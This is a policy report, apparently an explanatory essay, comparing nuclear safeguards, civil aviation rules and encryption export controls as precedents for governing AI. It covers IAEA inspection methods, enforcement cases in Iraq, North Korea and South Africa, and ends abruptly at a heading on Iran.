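# What nuclear inspections, civil aviation rules and the encryption disputes teach about governing AI

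## What makes a technology dual-use, and why is it hard to govern?

A dual-use technology serves both civilian purposes and military or intelligence ones. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few per cent for power-station fuel, and the same kind of plant can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. Aircraft designs can also be dual-use, as with the P-8 Poseidon, a military version of the Boeing 737 airliner that the US Navy uses to hunt submarines. Encryption programs scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, can protect a spy's report to a handler as well as a lawyer's letter to a client.

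Since 1945 governments have tried to keep the civilian benefits of dual-use technologies while limiting the military dangers, and people who want rules for artificial intelligence now look to that record for models. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, examined nuclear technology and encryption, among other cases, because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. Another frequent model is civil aviation, which has common safety rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

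Export law defines dual-use items by what they can be used for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses. The EU's list of goods that need an export permit has headings for nuclear materials, information security and aerospace, so all three of this report's examples belong to one legal category.

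Specialists in biological risk tend to look at the user instead. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) cites a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report that identified the problem as terrorists misusing techniques that others use legitimately. Researchers at the University of Maryland wanted oversight to cover accidents as well. The choice of definition matters in practice because a customs officer can check a shipment against a list of items, whereas applying a definition based on the user requires finding out what the buyer intends.

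### Detecting cheating without giving away secrets

Almost every technology has some military use, so the dual-use label alone explains little about why some are harder to govern than others. States have agreed to limits on long-range missiles, combat aircraft and chemical weapons, all of which have civilian counterparts, but they have failed to agree on any for cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 work by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, proposes two measures to explain the difference.

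The first measure, called distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian. It depends on physical features (a battleship has heavy guns and armour, while a pathogen is microscopic) and on whether military and civilian versions are developed through the same process. It also depends on whether armed forces deploy the technology in a recognisable pattern, and on how fast an owner could convert a civilian version to military use.

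Integration, the other measure, is the range of uses a technology has in the armed forces and the civilian economy, and how little those uses cost. Nuclear technology scores low despite its importance because it has only a few, expensive uses, at sites mostly isolated from other activity. Vaynman and Volpe score the military and civilian sides separately. Artillery, for example, has many military uses but almost no civilian use beyond avalanche control.

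Dual-use technology makes it hard for states to write an agreement that they can verify. Verification means gathering evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. When a civilian plant looks like a weapons plant, a rival needs more of that evidence, which means better spying or inspectors inside the building. But inspectors see more than the item they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe use the example of a treaty on armed drones. To confirm that a civilian factory was not making armed models, inspectors would have to go inside, where they could learn how the firm designs its power systems. They could also learn how much military production the country could manage in wartime, which would help an enemy choose targets. The more widely a country uses the technology, the more an inspection reveals.

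When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions look alike, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than governments will tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and they expect AI to fall into it. The table lists all four combinations and the number of historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe assign to each.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | What Vaynman and Volpe expect | Episodes | Example |
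|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible, with intrusive inspection | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible, with limited inspection or none | 16 | Fixed-wing aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Dead zone: agreement fails | 5 | Cyber weapons |

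### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology with which modern states have armed themselves, to avoid picking convenient cases. They compiled a list from earlier studies, checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and ended up with 24 technologies. Five of these (rockets, space technology, biological agents, drones and firearms) changed category over time, so they counted 29 episodes. For each, they looked at whether states had reached an agreement, what monitoring it contained, and what negotiators said about the obstacles. By their grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory and five are neutral. The last, biological technology since 1953, gives moderate support because states agreed to ban biological weapons but without any means of verification.

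That tally probably overstates the support for the theory. The same two researchers, Vaynman and Volpe, judged the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them. They count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support because the theory predicts failure there, but probably few governments ever wanted such an agreement. They grade early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which also lack agreements, only as neutral because, they argue, other factors made arms control unattractive.

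The more persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while missiles sat in hardened silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

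Other scholars credit better spy satellites for that success. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a declassified 1971 American intelligence estimate, which attributes the new clarity to differences between the rockets. The rocket case alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the satellites were improving in the same years.

Space technology became harder to govern as its military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. Early satellites had narrow purposes that American intelligence could identify, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without an inspection clause. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armies and shipping companies both came to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in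 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would expose too much about American military and civilian systems.

Political hostility does not fully explain these failures. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a second SALT agreement on missiles while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. The same governments were negotiating over different technologies in the same diplomatic climate.

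What happens inside a nuclear facility is hard to determine from outside, but nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. An American official observed in 1967 that intelligence services could often locate a nuclear facility but could rarely tell what went on inside without an inspection. States still accepted inspectors, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that this was partly because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks, ships or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

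The theory has limits that matter for the comparison with AI. It isolates the effect of technology and leaves aside whether states want an agreement. It also covers only limits on weapons, so its aircraft cases are treaties that cap air forces, not rules that make airliners safe. Encryption is missing from the data because Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only support other weapons. They note that most of the excluded technologies would count as hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreements limit them. The theory has therefore been tested directly on only one of the three precedents, the nuclear one. For dead-zone technologies, they suggest rules on behaviour instead of limits on possession, although other states would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

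Detecting a violation is only part of enforcing a rule. Robert Rosner, in his preface to the volume that Harris edited, points out that rules are effective only if regulators can identify violators and punish them. Investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but Rosner thought that tracing was far harder in biology, and perhaps impossible in practice for information technology. Even when everyone knows who the violator is, punishment may achieve little. Sanctions, for example, did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

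### The three precedents

The IAEA, founded in 1957, uses measures called safeguards to check that states use nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. Most states under safeguards have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they renounce nuclear weapons in return for benefits that include access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to IAEA figures for 2025, reported in July 2026 by the Egyptian news site El Balad in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises open only selected facilities, and India and Pakistan accept safeguards on specified items.

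The IAEA relies largely on physical evidence. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023 by the IAEA's own count. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its 35-country Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Iran is the current example. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* to the Board in November 2025 described the Council's earlier resolutions as back in force, including the demand that Iran suspend all enrichment.

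ICAO is a UN agency established under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The convention's annexes set standards for matters such as aircraft airworthiness, pilot licensing and accident investigation. Almost every state belongs. Each must follow the standards or report that it does not, and each has its own regulator to certify airlines, aircraft and crews. Military aircraft fall outside the convention. Evidence of compliance comes from certificates, ICAO's audits of national regulators, and accident reports. ICAO cannot ground an airliner, but other states can put pressure on a negligent state by refusing to recognise its certificates or keeping its airlines out of their airspace.

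The encryption dispute involved no comparable inspectorate. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. It also promoted key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of each decryption key so that the authorities can obtain it. The export rules bound people and companies under American jurisdiction, so a programmer in another country could write an equivalent program without US permission. Officials judged compliance from licence applications and the products themselves, and exporters who ignored the rules risked prosecution in an American court.

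| | IAEA safeguards | ICAO standards | Encryption dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of control | Nuclear material and facilities | Safety of international civil flight | Export of strong encryption; access to keys |
| Who must comply | About 190 states, to differing degrees | Almost every state, through its own regulator | Exporters under US law |
| Evidence | Inspections, samples, seals, cameras, satellite images | Certificates, audits, accident reports | Licence applications and the products themselves |
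| After a breach | Report to the Security Council; possible sanctions | Other states refuse certificates or bar airlines | Prosecution in US courts |

The three cases differ in purpose as well as in how they work. The IAEA verifies compliance with a prohibition. ICAO spreads safety standards that airlines and governments mostly want anyway. The encryption dispute was largely over one government's attempt to restrict a technology. People who propose "an IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for something different from those who propose "an ICAO for AI", and success in one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

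### The AI terms

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets these values. The developer's software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error and shifts every value slightly to reduce that error. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text. The final values, called the model weights, are stored in a computer file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware or train it further for new purposes.

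Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training one of the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Some developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and have no practical way to recall the copies.

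Vermeer found that effective regimes mostly control physical things, and that information is far harder to govern. AI depends on both. Inspectors could in principle count chips and data centres, but a copy of a model's weights can cross a border as easily as a copy of PGP. The amount of compute that counts as exceptional also rises over time. Rosner notes that a cheap laptop now far exceeds the computing power of the Manhattan Project, so a threshold that singles out a few laboratories today may eventually cover many ordinary users.

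## How do nuclear inspectors check that material is not being diverted?

Nuclear safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check that account against the material itself. They mainly look for diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use. Since the 1990s they have also looked for material and sites that governments never declared, which requires different tools.

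Measurements are never exact, so the IAEA has to decide how large a loss matters. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to build a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For weapon-usable material, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235), according to *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*, a critique from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group. For low-enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. Power-station fuel typically contains about 4 per cent uranium-235, so a significant quantity of it weighs nearly two tonnes.

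The IAEA also sets a target time, called a timeliness goal, for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of each material. These goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The goal is longer for plutonium in spent reactor fuel than for separated plutonium because the state would first have to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
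|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The one-month goal is still in use. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it in a letter dated 30 July 2025, while seeking access to nuclear facilities damaged in military attacks.

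Some specialists consider the significant quantities too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. By these estimates, a designer with little technical skill would need 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton explosion, somewhat larger than the one at Hiroshima, and a highly skilled one would need only 3 kg. The figures for highly enriched uranium are 16 kg and 5 kg. If these estimates are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb while taking less than the amount the IAEA aims to detect.

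### Checking the accounts against the material

A state entering a comprehensive agreement sends the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material. The state also supplies design information for each facility, such as the layout, the industrial process and the points where operators measure material. Inspectors compare the design information with the building, preferably during construction, while the pipework is still visible. They use it to work out how someone might remove material and where to put instruments.

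New kinds of reactor make this stage harder. In a conventional power station, inspectors can count fuel assemblies, which are large bundles of rods with serial numbers. In a pebble-bed reactor the fuel is many thousands of small balls, and in a molten salt reactor it can be a liquid. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes efforts to study both types, and floating reactors, early enough for designers to change the plant to suit inspection.

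The IAEA and the state then divide each facility into zones called material balance areas. The operator records everything that enters or leaves a zone, and the government passes reports to the IAEA. Periodically, usually once a year, the operator measures everything in the zone. Inspectors verify this physical inventory, and accountants compare it with the records using a simple equation:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

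Suppose a zone starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and sends out 60 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If the operator finds only 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or one of the measurements may have been slightly wrong.

Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting items, checking serial numbers and using portable detectors to identify the radiation that plutonium and uranium emit. They also send small samples to laboratories, including the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Spent fuel sits under several metres of water, and inspectors can look for the faint blue glow it produces there. It is harder to detect that someone has removed a few rods from an assembly. A better device for that check is among the 17 top priorities in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a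 list of needs addressed to governments and other donors.

Inspectors can check a random sample, which the state does not know in advance, instead of measuring everything. If a store holds 100 identical containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty eight of them to divert 8 kg. Inspectors who then open 20 containers at random have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. If they open 30, the chance is about 95 per cent.

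If the thief instead takes 80 grams from every container, each one still holds plutonium, so a quick check finds nothing wrong. Inspectors need precise measurements to notice the shortfall. The problem is much worse in plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas, where there are no fixed items to count. *Unsafeguardable* therefore identifies enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and fuel factories as the most difficult sites for the IAEA.

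### Losing 8 kg in a plant that handles 8 tonnes

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a planned output of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurement errors in the annual balance of a plant that size had a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 1 per cent of its output, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the balance would be too high or too low by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

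The IAEA therefore needs a threshold below which it treats a discrepancy as ordinary error. To keep the chance of a false alarm to no more than 5 per cent in a year when no material is diverted, the threshold must be about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss must then be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg (enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure), to have a 95 per cent chance of crossing the threshold.

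Stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. To detect that loss with the same confidence, the plant would need to reduce the uncertainty in its annual balance from 80 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium it handles.

Calculating the material balance every month instead of every year helps in part. About 667 kg passes through the plant each month, so an error of 1 per cent is under 7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg. A monthly balance also fits the one-month timeliness goal, which an annual balance cannot meet. But 22 kg is still nearly three significant quantities, and someone could divert 8 kg in a year by taking less than a kilogram a month. Adding up the monthly balances would reveal this only if the measurement errors tend to cancel out, but an instrument that reads 1 per cent too high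 in January will probably do the same in February.

According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of MIT blamed political as well as technical obstacles for the IAEA's difficulties at plants that process plutonium in bulk. He made the argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group.

The IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation was less worried. In findings published in the IAEA's statement for 2004, the group called the existing inspection criteria basically sound. Its priority was wider use of integrated safeguards, which combine routine inspections with the tools for finding undeclared activity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production* objects that this should not displace better accounting at declared plants. The objection is strong for large reprocessing plants, because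 better methods for finding a secret plant do not reduce an 80 kg uncertainty at a known one.

### Seals, cameras and continuous monitoring

Seals and cameras reduce how much material inspectors must measure again. After checking a container, an inspector can attach a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still stands. Cameras in storage halls and above fuel pools record whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

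In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium flows through pipes and tanks behind thick concrete walls, and it can leave by only a few routes. Sensors continuously record the level and density of the liquid in each tank. If the level falls in one tank without a matching rise in the next, the operator has to explain why. Radiation detectors can also cover the exits. These instruments let inspectors look for unexpected movements of plutonium as they happen, so they do not have to detect a loss of 8 kg from an annual balance that may be wrong by 80 kg.

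Cameras help a great deal, but they cannot always make up for poor accounts. A camera may show a crane lifting a flask without showing what is inside. A power failure leaves a gap in the record, and inspectors may then have to measure the contents of the store again. The chance that cameras would catch a clever thief is also hard to calculate, because it depends on whether inspectors have thought of the route the thief uses. With accounts, inspectors at least know how much material could go missing without being detected.

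The IAEA guards against equipment failure by using two independent systems at some sites. It reports that in the year to June 2025 it approved this arrangement for a spent-fuel store in Brazil. It also approved routine data transmission from power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which lets staff review some of the records without travelling there. Material is harder to monitor in transit, and the IAEA wants a secure way to track spent-fuel casks on the road without sending an inspector.

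### What each agreement lets inspectors see

An inspector's rights depend on the agreement the state has signed. Specialists often refer to the main types of agreement by the numbers of the IAEA information circulars (INFCIRCs) that contain the standard texts.

| Agreement | Where it applies | What inspectors may see |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/66 | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement specifies |
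| INFCIRC/153, the comprehensive agreement | States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All nuclear material in peaceful use, mainly through inspections at agreed points in declared facilities |
| Additional Protocol | States that accept it on top of another agreement | With a comprehensive agreement: information on the whole fuel cycle, and short-notice access to more places |
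| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Facilities that the IAEA selects from a list drawn up by the state |

These differences affect what a clean report means. An inspector in India may confirm that a safeguarded reactor is being used peacefully but have no right to enter a military reactor elsewhere in the country. The nuclear-armed states with voluntary offers can also withdraw material from safeguards. Their agreements give the IAEA some knowledge of their civilian industry but do not let inspectors check whether those states are building more weapons.

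Even under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors cannot go wherever they like. INFCIRC/153 requires them to avoid "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear work and to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA's statute also makes promoting atomic energy one of the agency's objectives. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, presents these provisions as evidence that governments deliberately designed inspections not to get in the way of the nuclear industry. That reading is fair, but governments also wanted the protections because they were worried about industrial espionage.

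The larger weakness was that the original system relied on the state's own list of sites. Traditional safeguards dealt only with diversion from declared plants, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, so they did not address the risk that a government would build a separate plant in secret. The discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991 led governments to draft the Additional Protocol, whose standard text the IAEA's board approved in 1997.

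Under the Protocol, a state must provide information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and inspectors can visit suspect nuclear-related facilities at short notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, the Protocol's main innovation is the greater authority it gives the IAEA to investigate whether undeclared activities exist. A state can cover equipment or otherwise protect sensitive information during a visit, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted it. By the IAEA's count, 144 states had a Protocol in force in June 2025, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not.

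Small quantities protocols are at the other extreme. They suspend most safeguards procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. The original version excused a state from sending an initial report and suspended the IAEA's right to inspect. The IAEA's board revised the text in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version in force in June 2025. The IAEA has stopped drawing conclusions about such states because it cannot check whether they have as little material as they claim.

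### Finding work that nobody has declared

To look for undeclared material, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. Enriching uranium or handling plutonium releases microscopic particles that are hard to clean away completely, and the laboratory can measure the mix of isotopes in a single particle. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium only to 4 per cent, it has to explain a particle enriched to 60 per cent.

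The explanation may be innocent, since secondhand equipment can carry particles from another country. It helps to know when the material was last purified. Uranium and plutonium slowly decay into other elements after purification, so a laboratory can in principle estimate the date from the amount of those elements in a particle. The IAEA lists this ability among its top priorities for outside support. The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua.

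Swabs are useful only once inspectors have reached a building, and satellite images help them decide which buildings to visit. Analysts look for new construction, security fences, cooling equipment and changes in traffic. The IAEA wants to make more use of radar images, which, unlike ordinary photographs, work at night and through cloud, and of thermal images, which can show whether a building is giving off heat. Neither can show what is inside a centrifuge hall. Staff also read scientific papers and news reports, study trade records and consider information from other governments, including intelligence.

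The IAEA compares what the state reports, what inspectors find in the field, and what comes from open sources and third parties. Each source has its own bias. For example, a government may leave something out of its declaration, and a rival government may pass on false or selective intelligence. If the sources conflict, the agency has reason to ask questions or request a visit.

### Deciding where to inspect

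The IAEA varies its effort from country to country. For each state, a team of specialists works out how the state could acquire a significant quantity of material suitable for a weapon. The state might take low-enriched uranium from a declared store and enrich it further in a secret plant, or misuse a declared reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel. The team estimates how long each route would take, given the state's existing facilities and skills.

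To make these estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model secret facility with standard processing times. The agency classes a route as near term if it would take up to two years, medium term if between two and five, and long term if more than five. Inspectors concentrate on short routes and those that involve enrichment, reprocessing or weapon-usable material. The team then chooses the mix of inspections, cameras, samples and desk research for that state.

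By June 2025 the IAEA had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a good record. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. This uses inspectors' time well if the estimates are right, but an error could leave an important route with too little attention. Estimates of a state's ability to build a secret plant are less certain than a count of its fuel assemblies, so the IAEA reassesses each state's technical abilities at set intervals.

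### The yearly conclusion about each state

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. A state can receive the "broader conclusion" that all of its nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it has a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and inspectors find no sign of diversion, misuse of facilities or undeclared activity. Otherwise the IAEA's conclusion normally covers only the material that the state has declared. The table gives the results for 2025 as El Balad reported them.

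| Result for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; evaluation of possible undeclared activity continues | 63 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol in force | 32 |
| Material or items under INFCIRC/66 remained in peaceful use | 3 |
| Material under voluntary offers remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows | 5 |
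| Iran, which the IAEA treated separately | 1 |
| No conclusion, because of an old small quantities protocol | 11 |

The IAEA thus drew some conclusion for 179 of 190 states, but drew the strongest, known as the broader conclusion, for only 75. That number has hardly changed since the end of 2022, when Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) put it at 74. A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion without being accused of wrongdoing. The EU (2026) noted in June that Ukraine had again not received it because conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. For Iran, the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities.

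For 2024, the IAEA could not draw conclusions about 15 states with old small quantities protocols. Four of them updated their protocols during 2025, which reduced the number to 11.

States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, because it lets the IAEA use integrated safeguards and drop some routine checks. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running in the 2025 report, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. Each conclusion covers only one year, so the IAEA has to reassess the state annually. Even the broader conclusion means only that a thorough search found no sign of secret work, which doesn't prove that none exists.

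### More material, a flat budget

Field inspection takes a lot of labour. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. That is equivalent to having about 38 people in the field every day. Inspectors made more than 3,000 visits to more than 1,300 sites that year. By 2025 the number of sites had passed 1,400, but the number of visits had fallen slightly.

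The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the agency's operational regular budget. This is about €900,000 for each state under safeguards, and it covers laboratories, equipment and analysis as well as inspections. Governments rejected a proposal to raise the agency's regular budget in line with prices and agreed to keep it at its 2025 level in cash terms, which cut €51 million from the agency's plans over two years, across all its programmes.

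Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned in the same document that the amount of material under safeguards was already at a record and would grow rapidly if countries carried out their plans to triple nuclear power. A conventional reactor with countable fuel is fairly simple to inspect, but another large enrichment or reprocessing plant could require permanent monitoring and many more laboratory measurements. Nuclear-powered ships are also a problem because their fuel moves, sometimes aboard military vessels that their owners do not want inspectors to enter.

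The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency increasingly depends on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods. More than 20 governments and the European Commission run support programmes that provide money, staff or technology. The agency hopes to persuade some of them to commit money for longer periods, and it is considering a fund that private companies could also contribute to.

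## What happened when states hid nuclear work or shut inspectors out?

Better cameras and a bigger budget do little to help the IAEA if a government hides a site or refuses to let inspectors in. The agency has no police force, so when a state breaks the rules, enforcement depends on a series of political decisions by other governments, and any of several countries can halt it.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

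Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state is in non-compliance, and no country has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

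Article 19 of a comprehensive agreement lets the Board report a state to the Council when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, even if there is no proof of cheating. Without that provision, a government could avoid a report by keeping inspectors out.

The Board can impose a few penalties itself, such as cutting off technical aid or suspending a state's rights as a member. These matter little to a government determined to build a bomb. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but it needs nine votes out of 15, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision.

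| Stage | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The inspected state, in practice | Refusal of access, or withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice |
| Finding of non-compliance | Board of Governors, by majority | Too few votes |
| Report to the Security Council | Board of Governors, by majority | Repeated postponement |
| Sanctions | Security Council, by nine votes of 15 | A veto by one permanent member |

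### Iraq: a secret programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. About twice a year, inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, and they never found any missing. In undeclared buildings on the same site, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their main method used calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with powerful magnets. American engineers had used calutrons in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few foreign experts were looking for them.

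Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors far wider powers. In April 1991 the Security Council made access to any site a condition of the ceasefire. That June, inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying calutrons away from a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. In July the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state.

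Iraq also tried to exploit the time between inspections of its declared nuclear material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha. Inspectors came about every six months, so Iraq could hope to finish before they noticed. Bombing in January 1991 halted the plan, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995.

Iraq's main programme did not depend on declared material, so even perfect accounts of that material would have missed it. Governments drafted the Additional Protocol to close that gap.

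### North Korea: a false declaration exposed, and a bomb anyway

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In its initial report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon reprocessing plant to check this account.

Laboratories dated North Korea's plutonium by measuring the americium that had built up in it as it decayed. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to come from the same operation. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, although the samples could not show how much more.

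American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council only urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, and China abstained from that vote.

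Negotiations with the United States achieved more. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty with one day's notice, saying it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

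The inspectors caught the false declaration within months of starting work, roughly 14 years before that test. Better measurements would not have changed the outcome much, because North Korea refused to cooperate and the Council was reluctant to act.

### South Africa: reconstructing the past with the owner's help

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and then dismantled them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993. The IAEA had to determine whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

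Inspectors went through years of operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant to draw up a material balance, which compared the natural uranium that went in with the enriched product and depleted waste that came out. They also interviewed staff, visited the former weapons buildings, and watched South Africa fill in the shafts it had dug for nuclear tests.

The IAEA found that South Africa's declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. That finding has a margin of error, as it would at any plant that handles material in bulk, but South Africa let inspectors go almost anywhere and explained the discrepancies they found. North Korea had a much smaller nuclear history, yet the IAEA never managed to reconstruct it.

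### Iran and the 2015 deal

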